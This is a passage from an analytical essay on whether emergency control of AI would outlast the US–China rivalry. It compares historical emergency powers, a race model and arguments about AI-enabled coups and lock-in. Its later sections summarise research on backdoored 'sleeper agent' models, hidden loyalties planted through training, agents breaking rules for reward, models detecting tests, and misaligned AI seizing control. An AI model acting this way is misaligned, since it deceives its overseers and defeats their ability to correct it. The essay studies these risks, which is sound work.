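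The orders also affect few people outside the defense industry. None of the new orders in 2024 applied to a private inventor working without government support, although 25 of the previous year's orders did.

### How AI differs

In 1946 no company wanted to take over the bomb plants, which the government had paid for. DuPont, which had built and run the plutonium works at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, was glad to leave. The government had returned the railways to private control in 1920 partly because they had private owners. AI laboratories also have private owners, and their shareholders, customers and lawyers would press for their return if the government took control, so permanent state control is less likely than it was for nuclear energy. The pressure would be weaker if the government had bought the companies outright or if secure military contracts had become more profitable than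 ordinary business.

Nuclear energy had no customers in 1945, so the government monopoly cost businesses little at first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stated that nobody could yet determine the effect of civilian uses. When companies and politicians saw a commercial future for reactors, Congress began to open the industry, during the Cold War. AI already had a large commercial market before anyone seriously proposed to nationalise it. If the nuclear case is a guide, commercial demand could loosen control of AI even while the rivalry with China continues. It would probably loosen military secrecy less, because Congress kept the restricted data rules when it opened nuclear power to companies.

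The bomb also had few designers, most of whom worked for the government. Knowledge of how to build AI is spread across companies and universities in many countries, and some of it is published. The experience of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, suggests what would happen if the government tried to make such knowledge secret. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order for a data-encryption device. His department might already have sent a report on the work to anyone who asked, and he worried he would have to prove he had not leaked it. The order caused an outcry in the press, and the government lifted it within two months.

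Nuclear control has also never depended on secrecy alone. Nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from Morland's article alone, because a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is very hard to make and which governments can guard and weigh. The rough equivalents in AI are advanced chips and the weights of trained models. Governments can try to track chips, but companies buy them in huge numbers for ordinary business. Companies can lock weights away, but copying weights is much easier than making plutonium, and many Chinese companies publish theirs.

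## How long other emergency powers have lasted

People remember the Manhattan Project partly because so much of its secrecy survived. A fairer test of whether emergency powers last includes both those that ended and those that stayed. The eight below differ in what prompted them and how they turned out.

| Power | Trigger and start | Renewals | Latest position | What has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
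| Defense Production Act | Korean War, 1950 | At least 53 | Most of it runs to December 11, 2026 | Legal power and use |
| Iran emergency | Hostage crisis, 1979 | Every year | In force after more than 45 years | Legal power and use |
| Export controls under emergency orders | Expiry of the export statute, 1994 and 2001 | Every year | Permanent statute since 2018 | Legal power and use |
| Bulk collection of US telephone records | September 11 attacks, 2001 | Congress renewed the supporting law until 2015 | Ended in 2015 | Very little |
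| Section 702 surveillance | September 11 attacks; statute of 2008 | 2012, 2018, 2024 and short extensions in 2026 | Statute lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues | Use |
| French state of emergency | Paris attacks, 2015 | Six | Ended in 2017 | Milder versions of four powers |
| Pandemic restrictions | COVID-19, 2020 | Varied by country | Nearly all ended | Some laws and habits |
| US power-plant orders | Feared electricity shortages, 2025 | Every 90 days | Renewals continued into 2026 | Too early to say |

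### The Defense Production Act after Korea

Congress passed the DPA less than three months after North Korea invaded South Korea. In 1953, the year the fighting stopped, Congress cut the act from seven titles to three. Besides the power to requisition property, the government lost powers to control wages and prices, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer and property loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Those powers had directly affected workers and shoppers, whereas the ones Congress kept work mainly through the government's dealings with companies.

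The watchdog counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, or about one every 17 months. Renewals in 2014 and 2019 lasted five and six years (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but since late 2025 Congress has passed only short extensions. It moved the expiry date to January 30, 2026, then to September 30, then to December 11. In June, Representative Gary Palmer proposed an extension to September 2031 with no other changes (Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). By early December, negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding law that would last into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). That law might also extend the act, as the September one did.

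The act has also lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and for several weeks in late 2025. During the first lapse, which covered the whole Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to have military orders filled first, so the government kept some of the control the act had given it. A few sections never expire, including the one on reviewing foreign takeovers, which is the American counterpart of the Chinese review that blocked the Manus deal.

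Congress also widened the act while renewing it. Testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025) lists several changes, including making energy a strategic material that the government can direct under Title I and allowing some foreign businesses to count as domestic when they apply for financial help. A joint committee that Congress had created to oversee the act stopped work in 1977, while the powers it oversaw continued.

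The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, is now used to fund energy projects. In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the act, without specifying in the statute what the money was for. The Energy Department has since offered up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal and $42 million for a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). To justify the pipeline money, officials cited a presidential finding that adequate gas capacity is critical to American defense operations. The administration also said that using the act to fund oil refining would lower fuel prices, though experts doubted it (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026)).

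In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) blames administrations of both parties for stretching "national defense" to cover whatever industries they want to subsidise. A defender of the act could reply that armies need fuel and electricity, and that elected legislators approved the wider definitions. Either way, the growth in the act's use has been in spending, and a pipeline company that takes federal money is in a very different position from one that receives a federal order.

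### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

In 1973 a special Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force. President Roosevelt had declared one during the banking crisis of 1933, and President Truman another during the Korean War. President Nixon had added two, one in 1970 over a postal strike that lasted about a week and one in 1971 over the country's balance of payments. Together, the declarations kept some 470 provisions of federal law available to the president.

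Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the powers based on these declarations two years later and introduced the yearly renewals. The act did reduce emergency powers, but the reduction came 45 years after the banking crisis.

The new rule has been easy to satisfy. President Carter declared an emergency on November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. They have explained in their renewal notices that relations with Iran are not back to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements that freed the hostages. The danger Carter named lasted 14 months, though nobody can say that Iran itself stopped being a danger, since the United States went to war with it in 2026. Most of the later sanctions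 on Iran rest on a separate emergency that President Clinton declared in 1995.

By late 2025 presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the act, and about 50 were still in force. Most of those 50 impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals. Few American voters feel the effects of these sanctions, and a president who let an emergency lapse might seem to be rewarding an enemy. The proportion still in force also slightly overstates how long emergencies last, because some were declared in 2025 and had hardly had time to end.

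### Export controls without a statute

Congress passed the first export-control law of the Cold War in 1949 and set it to expire after about two years. Congress then kept renewing or replacing the law until the 1990s, when members who wanted to help exporters and members who worried about security could not agree on a new one.

The statute expired in August 1994. Clinton declared a national emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most sanctions, to keep the existing rules in place. Congress revived the statute in November 2000, but only for nine months. When it expired again, President George W. Bush declared another emergency, which his successors renewed. Export controls therefore rested on emergency powers for about 23 of the 24 years from 1994 to 2018. Both presidents declared emergencies because Congress had failed to renew the law, not because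 of an invasion or attack. Without it, foreigners might have bought sensitive technology freely.

In August 2018 Congress made the controls permanent in the Export Control Reform Act, largely because of concern about China. The defense bill that contained the act also renewed the DPA but kept its end date. Export controls are the strongest case of persistence among the eight, since a temporary law was replaced by an emergency renewed each year and then by a permanent law. The Commerce Department used the permanent law against Anthropic in June 2026.

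Most industrial countries control exports of military technology, and Congress would have had good reason to want such controls even if the Soviet Union had never existed, so not all of this is a leftover from the early Cold War. In the years without a statute, presidents kept a policy that Congress had never rejected, but without the vote it would normally have needed.

### Two surveillance programmes after September 11

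The September 11 attacks led to two large programmes run by the NSA. One ended after 14 years and the other is still running.

The first collected records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. President George W. Bush secretly authorised it in October 2001. From 2006 a secret court approved it under section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the government demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress renewed section 215 several times while most Americans did not know that officials thought it covered everybody's calls.

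Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The next year a federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. Section 215 lapsed on June 1. The next day Congress passed a law that revived it but banned bulk collection from that November. After that, the NSA had to ask telephone companies for records linked to particular suspects. The agency stopped requesting these records in 2019, after technical faults had given it records it had no right to hold. Congress let the broader version of section 215 expire in March 2020, except for investigations already under way, and had not restored it five years later.

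The second programme monitors the emails, calls and texts of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. It also collects messages that Americans exchange with them. It too began in secret after the attacks. Congress legalised it in 2008 through section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from this programme (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). Nobody outside the government can easily check that figure, but officials could never make a comparable claim for the telephone records.

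Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, for the first time since it was enacted in 2008. Congress was divided partly over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' messages. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to extend the power to 2029 without a warrant requirement. In the weeks before the June deadline, members seemed to be moving towards a three-year compromise. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally support the intelligence agencies refused to renew the power while he might control it, and on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill.

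The lapse changed little in practice. By law, the surveillance court's annual approvals last their full term even if the statute ends first. The court had issued the latest on March 17, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, cites a 2008 case in which Yahoo refused to comply during a gap between two laws and the court ruled that the order still bound it. A company that refuses now risks a fine of $250,000 a day. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026).

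The NSA is still using Section 702 even though Congress has let it expire, whereas the DPA's allocation power remains in force but is little used. Legislators let Section 702 lapse because they distrusted the person who would hold the power, not because they thought terrorists had stopped being dangerous. Neither Higgs nor Posner and Vermeule make such distrust central to their accounts.

The danger cited to justify Section 702 has also changed. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader, quotes a June statement in which Trump called the power one reason for military success in Venezuela and Iran. Some senior Democrats wanted to renew it before their party took control of Congress in January, because they expected the new Congress to add stricter limits. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought such limits, felt he had never been so close to winning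 them (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

### France and the pandemic

France declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, while terrorists were still attacking Paris. It used a 1955 law from the Algerian war. Officials could confine people to their homes without a trial and search homes without a judge's approval. Police carried out more than 4,000 such searches. Parliament extended the emergency six times, once after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, and it ended on November 1, 2017.

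Two days before France's state of emergency ended, President Macron signed a law that moved four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict suspects' movements and search homes. But they now needed a judge's approval for a search, and they had to let a suspect move around at least his own town. The four powers were due to expire on December 31, 2020. Parliament extended them by seven months and then, in July 2021, made them permanent.

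French law gave the police clearly greater powers in 2022 than in 2014, even though the state of emergency had ended, so its end did not show that control had receded. Attacks continued in the years between, including the murder of the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in 2020, so parliament may have been responding to a danger that was still present.

Governments rolled back COVID-19 restrictions much further. In the spring of 2020 most of the world's governments told people to stay at home. Thomas Hale and colleagues at Oxford recorded such rules day by day in more than 180 countries for *A global panel database of pandemic policies* (2021) and continued until the end of 2022. By then most governments had reopened schools and dropped their stay-at-home orders. China, the largest exception, abandoned its strict controls that December. Swiney saw governments postponing the end dates of their measures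 in June 2020, but in most countries those measures did eventually end.

The Oxford data show which rules people had to follow, but not which legal powers governments kept. In Britain, the main temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, after two years, but Parliament made wider use of video links in court permanent, a change that poses little danger. The US government used a public-health order to expel migrants at the border from March 2020 until May 2023, long after most Americans had returned to normal life.

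Hungary had the worst outcome among the democracies that used emergency powers. Viktor Orbán's government gained the power to rule by decree in March 2020. In May 2022, days before the pandemic emergency was due to end, it declared another because of the war in neighbouring Ukraine, and parliament extended that emergency for years. The war did send many refugees into Hungary, but the new emergency also let the government keep nearly the same powers.

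In some American states, emergency powers ended up weaker than they were before the Covid-19 pandemic. Kaiser Health News found in September 2021 that at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently limited public-health powers, for example by letting legislators overrule a health officer. Emergency control had annoyed so many voters that legislators became suspicious of the power itself. The idea that emergencies only ever increase government power can't explain these laws.

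### Power plants and AI

Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February, the Senate rejected a resolution to end it. In April, he signed an order on the electricity grid that named AI data centres as one cause of a surge in demand.

The Energy Department then used an older legal authority to keep ageing power plants open. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the energy secretary order a plant to run in an emergency, even if the president has not declared a national emergency. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Earlier secretaries had used the authority mostly for storms, heat waves and similar short crises.

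In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open. He renewed the order in August and November and again in 2026, and issued similar orders for plants in other states. Michigan's utility regulator said there was no emergency because the state produced more electricity than it needed. The plant's owner said that keeping it open had cost a net $80 million by the end of September 2025, which customers across several states have to pay.

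Michigan's attorney general, other states and environmental groups challenged the orders in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that a plant closure that its owner had planned for years is not an emergency. The 90-day limit makes such challenges difficult, because an order can expire and be replaced by another before judges have considered it. The limit was meant to keep use of the power brief, but in practice the orders have been renewed when they reached it.

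Officials have a reasonable case that demand for electricity is growing faster than utilities expected. But demand from AI may grow for many years, far longer than a storm lasts. If an emergency lasts as long as electricity is scarce, 90-day orders could be renewed indefinitely. The DPA money for coal plants also suggests that the orders could last a long time, since few owners upgrade a plant that they expect to close within months.

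### Emergencies and democratic decline

The best-known cross-country study is *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, using data from V-Dem, a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions each year. In their statistical models, democracies were 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one.

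This is a relative increase. If a country had a 4 percent chance of beginning to decline in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would raise that chance to 7 percent, so decline would still be unlikely that year.

It is harder to establish whether emergencies cause the damage, because governments declare them during wars, uprisings and economic collapses, any of which can damage a democracy without a decree. Researchers can adjust for the dangers they have measured, but two countries with similar figures for unrest may face very different risks. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency as a first step. The decree makes his plan easier, but if decrees were banned, he might just try another way. The result therefore supports watching governments closely during emergencies, but the 75 percent figure does not measure how much damage emergencies themselves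 do.

Lührmann and Rooney's evidence bears more directly on whether oversight survives an emergency than on whether the emergency power ends, and their study does not measure how long such powers last. An emergency's length can differ from the harm it does to democracy. The United States renewed the Iran emergency every year without obvious harm to its elections, while a leader could badly damage a democracy during an emergency that lasts only six months.

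### Which powers tend to last

The eight cases differ most clearly in who bears the burden of the control. Lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's daily life, and governments dropped them within about three years. Wage and price controls under the DPA ended in 1953. Sanctions, export controls and section 702 are aimed at foreigners and have lasted for decades, even though some of them also affect Americans. The telephone programme is a partial exception. It covered almost every American, but they could not object while it was secret, so it lasted 12 years before it became public and about two and a half years after.

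A power also lasts longer if officials can use it against a new danger. Officials have used the DPA to respond to North Korea, a virus and high fuel prices. Lockdowns are useful against infectious disease and very little else, so once people no longer feared the disease, supporters of lockdowns had no other argument for them.

By both standards, controls on AI chip exports and on foreigners' access to models look likely to last, and they would be as useful against a future rival as against China. Measures that take a popular product away from American customers, as the June order did with Fable 5, look more like lockdowns.

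These patterns come from only eight cases, most of which are famous because something survived. Suppose governments create 100 emergency powers and 20 last. If writers discuss nine in ten of the survivors but only one in ten of the others, readers will hear about 18 powers that lasted and 8 that ended. They will think that about 70 percent of emergency powers last, when only 20 percent do.

The opposite error is also possible, since some powers survive because nobody pays attention to them, as the old secrecy orders on patents did. The safest evidence comes from complete lists, which record a power whether or not anyone finds it interesting. The list of national emergencies declared under the 1976 act comes closest, and about 40 of the 90 had ended by late 2025. That is too many for a strict ratchet, but more than half were still in force, even though Congress wrote the law to stop emergencies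 from dragging on.

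## Whether the AI rivalry can end, and whether AI makes control harder to undo

After both world wars, American officials knew when the fighting had ended, and millions of the people who had carried out wartime controls wanted to go home. The rivalry with China may never have such a clear end, and AI may do much of the work for which governments have needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, so control would depend less on people who want to go home. If so, control of AI will be harder to undo than earlier emergencies suggest.

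### Why there may be no victory day

To win the AI rivalry outright, a country would need a lead that its rival could not close. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several reasons to doubt that such a lead would last. The political scientist James Fearon thinks a country could protect its nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to copy whatever the leader invents. In the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A country that came first would then have to defend its lead, or stop everyone else from catching up, indefinitely.

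An agreement might end the AI race without a winner. But inspectors would have to keep checking compliance for as long as anyone knew how to build the systems, so the agreement could replace some emergency controls with permanent ones.

Still, a rivalry can end without a surrender. The Cold War ended when Soviet politics changed, although the weapons both sides had feared still exist. Control can also loosen while a rivalry continues. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, during the Cold War, and Washington has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling AI chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take the chip sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race.

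If the threat never ended, Higgs's theory that some emergency control outlasts the emergency would also remain untested. The people living under that control might not care whether it continued only because the threat did or would have continued anyway.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can keep up a rivalry that neither wants, because in a security dilemma each side's precautions alarm the other. No world authority protects states from one another, so each tends to judge its rivals by what they could do. The state that armed first then takes its rival's response as proof that it was right to worry.

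The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, provokes little alarm because it can't be used to invade another country.

Few uses of AI are purely defensive. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in a rival's. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win. Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers, but even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders act too quickly.

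Fear of a rival's future strength adds to the danger, because states have sometimes gone to war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI would lead to such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and war could already break out in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

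They conclude that by racing, the United States risks losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. They also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by its public behaviour, but think it might start if Americans keep acting as though it were. China's limits on its engineers' travel fit this account, but the government might have imposed them anyway to keep its experts.

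Some precautions reassure a rival. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for keeping AI under control could reassure a rival in the same way, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

### A mathematical model of the race

Rivalry can also push developers to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. The model seems to support merging competitors and keeping secrets, both of which governments do in emergencies.

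In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an *e* above 1, which the model does not cover.

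Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*)

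At this point, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The table gives the chance in other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
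|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes every case safer, and having fewer teams also makes these cases safer. Greater natural differences in ability help too, because a team then gains less by skipping safety precautions. Doubling µ to 2 would remove the danger from the first case in the table.

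More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to gamble. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. With two teams, the lead averages one third, so at full enmity the average safety level is also one third. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a team with a lead of 0.6 can take much more care than one with a lead of 0.1.

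The support for merging competitors is weaker than it looks, because American companies are probably less hostile to one another than the American and Chinese governments would be. If a merger turned five mildly hostile teams (*e* = 0.5) into two very hostile national ones (*e* = 1), and every team knew every team's capabilities, the danger would stay at about 67 percent.

The case for secrecy has a similar weakness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. In the security dilemma, each side assumes the worst because it doesn't know its rival's strength. The model cannot represent this, because every team in it knows from the start exactly how hostile the others are and what range of capabilities they might have.

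The model also leaves out theft between teams, shared safety research, sabotage, learning from near misses, and any restraint by customers, courts or regulators. The paper mentions some possible refinements, such as different levels of enmity and uncertain information.

The model leaves out what happens after someone wins, which is its main gap on the question of whether control lasts. It assumes that the first powerful AI settles the race, but in the real rivalry a company that comes first may lose its lead within months. The model therefore helps explain why competitors might take risks, but not whether a government would give back the powers it took in order to win.

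### Doing without soldiers and officials

In January 1946, thousands of American soldiers demonstrated in Manila and other cities because the army had slowed their return home. The government could not easily ignore them, since it could not run an army without soldiers. That same year, farmers helped end price controls by keeping their cattle off the market.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A coup has sometimes needed only a few battalions, but the rest of the army had to stand aside and officials had to keep working for the new rulers. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group would need far fewer people to agree. The group might be a head of state and his advisers, military officers or the executives of an AI company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers:

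- **Loyalty to one leader.** An institution could openly build its AI systems to obey the person at the top. A human officer might refuse an illegal order, but a system built in this way would carry it out.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone with access to training could make a model secretly serve him while it appears to serve everyone. If developers then used that model to build its successors, the loyalty could spread to later models and eventually reach the armed forces.
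- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons, while everyone who might stop them had weaker tools.

An illegal order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people have to agree to it. Suppose an order needs ten officials, and each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If AI does the work of eight of them, only two have to agree, and the chance rises to 0.8^2, or 64 percent. Real officials watch what the others do, so a single refusal may encourage more.

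A government that gained emergency powers lawfully can keep control without a coup by continuing to use them. But it too needs people to read reports, watch suspects and enforce orders, and they may resign, leak documents or demand to go home. If AI did this work, the government would need fewer of these people. Control would also cost less, so voters and legislators would have less reason to end it.

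Governments and companies are already arguing about what military AI systems should refuse to do, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Building refusals into these systems could provide the check that soldiers' consciences once did, but unelected company executives would decide what the systems refuse.

AI could also strengthen oversight. A legislature could require government AI systems to obey the law over any individual, keep records that officials cannot delete, and report illegal orders. Such a system might resist pressure better than a frightened official. Whether replacing officials with AI weakens the limits on a government therefore depends on who sets the AI's instructions and who can inspect them.

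### How control might last for centuries

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider much longer periods. They use "lock-in" to mean that an important feature of the long-term future, previously uncertain, now has only a few likely outcomes. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, but they say much less about how likely this is.

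Their argument begins with the reasons why past governments changed, and considers how AGI might remove each one.

| Source of change | Past example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | One institution dominates the whole world |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and their owners can keep copies |
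| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The dominant institution is too strong for any group that an invention helps |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or fail to stop one | AI systems replace the soldiers |

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the two communist states. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

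An institution would also have to prevent its own goals from changing. Its staff could store AI systems that could interpret the original goals, keep copies in many places, and consult them when a new problem arose. If the copies gave different answers, the institution could follow the majority. If each of three copies had an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least two going wrong would be about 0.03 percent. Voting would not help if all the copies had the same fault.

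All this depends on solving the alignment problem, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem, because it would need only human-level AI and, without competitors, its designers could test the system for as long as they liked. They admit they cannot rule out every way a system's goals might drift. If alignment fails, they think misaligned AI would probably end up in charge, and the public would still not regain control.

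The institution's leaders could first make it stable for a few decades, then use that time to make it last longer. An emergency AI programme might become long-lasting in this way even if nobody planned to rule for centuries.

The two reasons for expecting control to last, an endless threat and AI lock-in, are hard to combine in their most extreme forms. An endless threat requires a rival that stays dangerous, while the lock-in argument mainly concerns an institution with no serious rival. A race also encourages developers to cut back on the testing needed to make AI reliably obedient. A milder combination is more plausible, in which two rival governments each use AI to tighten control at home and cite the other as the reason.

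Lock-in could also preserve things many people want, such as democracy or basic rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival countries might jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise that neither trusts the other to keep. This might end the rivalry, but the enforcement would then be very hard to undo.

### Several developers, lawsuits and the spread of AI

Several companies in at least two countries now build very capable AI. Anyone who tried to seize power with one company's model would face opponents using similar models from the others. A plotter would need people inside each company to give all the models hidden loyalties. This protection would disappear if the government merged the companies' laboratories.

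American companies also have lawyers, lobbyists and shareholders. But Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon had mixed results, and the final rulings took months. At that pace, courts can undo a slow expansion of control better than a sudden seizure of power.

If competitors match a new model within months, exclusive access to it does not last long, but it could still last long enough for a coup, which can take only a few days. Wider access would let more small groups carry out serious cyberattacks, which governments could cite as a reason for more control.

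The advantage from better AI may also be smaller than these arguments assume. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even a brilliant weapon design still has to go through procurement and manufacturing. Software needs machines or people to guard a street. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and technicians, so AI might leave a government dependent on a smaller group of workers, who could still refuse to cooperate.

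### Which premises are observed and which are forecasts

| Premise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Each country's precautions alarm the other | Observed, as when Beijing questioned Nvidia after an American proposal to track chips |
| Officials cite the race when they reject safety rules | Observed in Washington, but its effect on companies' precautions is uncertain |
| AI replaces people who might refuse to cooperate | Partly observed in software engineering; a forecast for most work in armies and ministries |
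| A developer can hide a model's real behaviour from testers | Observed in experiments; no publicly known case of a hidden political loyalty in a commercial model |
| AI reliably obeys one person or institution in dangerous situations | A forecast |
| A few people have exclusive access to the best AI | Observed for limited periods; a forecast for a gap large enough to seize a country |
| One country gains a decisive and lasting lead | A forecast |
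| An institution keeps its goals for centuries | A forecast |

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. A hidden political loyalty would be more complicated, because the model would have to recognise many situations in which it could help whoever it secretly served.

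AI that reliably obeys looks further away. Rendall and colleagues cite recent incidents in which AI agents knowingly broke their rules to earn a reward, and evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. Both make hidden loyalties harder to detect, but they also make it riskier to hand an army or a police force to AI, because a leader who replaced his officers with such systems might lose control to them.

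Observable behaviour therefore supports part of the case that the rivalry will drag on, but the case that AI will make control almost impossible to undo relies mainly on forecasts. Even without superintelligence, AI could make control harder to undo. If ordinary AI let an agency monitor many more companies with far fewer staff, its controls would cost less to maintain and depend on fewer people who might object. An early sign would be an agency issuing more orders and opening more investigations while its workforce shrank.

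## Emergency control against a danger common to all states

If developers lost control of a superintelligent AI, the country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals. Rendall and colleagues regard this danger as new to the AI arms race, whereas earlier arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken and stumbling into war. A government that took the danger seriously would have a reason to accept limits on its own companies if other governments did the same.

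### When a common enemy brings rivals together

The "common-enemy effect" is the tendency of people or groups to cooperate more when they face a shared threat. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews research on it from several disciplines and counts nature as a possible enemy, as well as a person or a group. The idea also appeals to politicians. On a walk during their 1985 summit in Geneva, President Reagan asked the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev whether he would help the United States against an alien attack. Gorbachev was puzzled but agreed, according to SPSP, an American society of psychologists.

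Whether cooperation makes sense for each side depends on the kind of threat. De Jaegher and Hoyer's *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* compares a natural threat with an enemy who strikes at the weakest point. Against a natural threat, everyone's protection is the sum of all efforts, as when villages pile sandbags along the same river. When an enemy strikes at the weakest point, protection is only as good as the smallest effort.

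The made-up payoffs below show what one state gains or loses in each case. Defending lowers a state's payoff by 3. Against the flood, each state that defends adds 2 to both states' payoffs. Against the enemy, defending adds 4 to each state's payoff if both defend, and nothing otherwise.

| | Other state defends | Other state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural threat: defend | 1 | −1 |
| Natural threat: do nothing | 2 | 0 |
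| Enemy: defend | 1 | −3 |
| Enemy: do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A state facing the natural threat does better by doing nothing, whatever the other state does, so both free-ride and the river floods. A state facing the enemy does best by matching what the other does. Game theorists call the second case a stag hunt, and it has the same structure as the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in the AI race.

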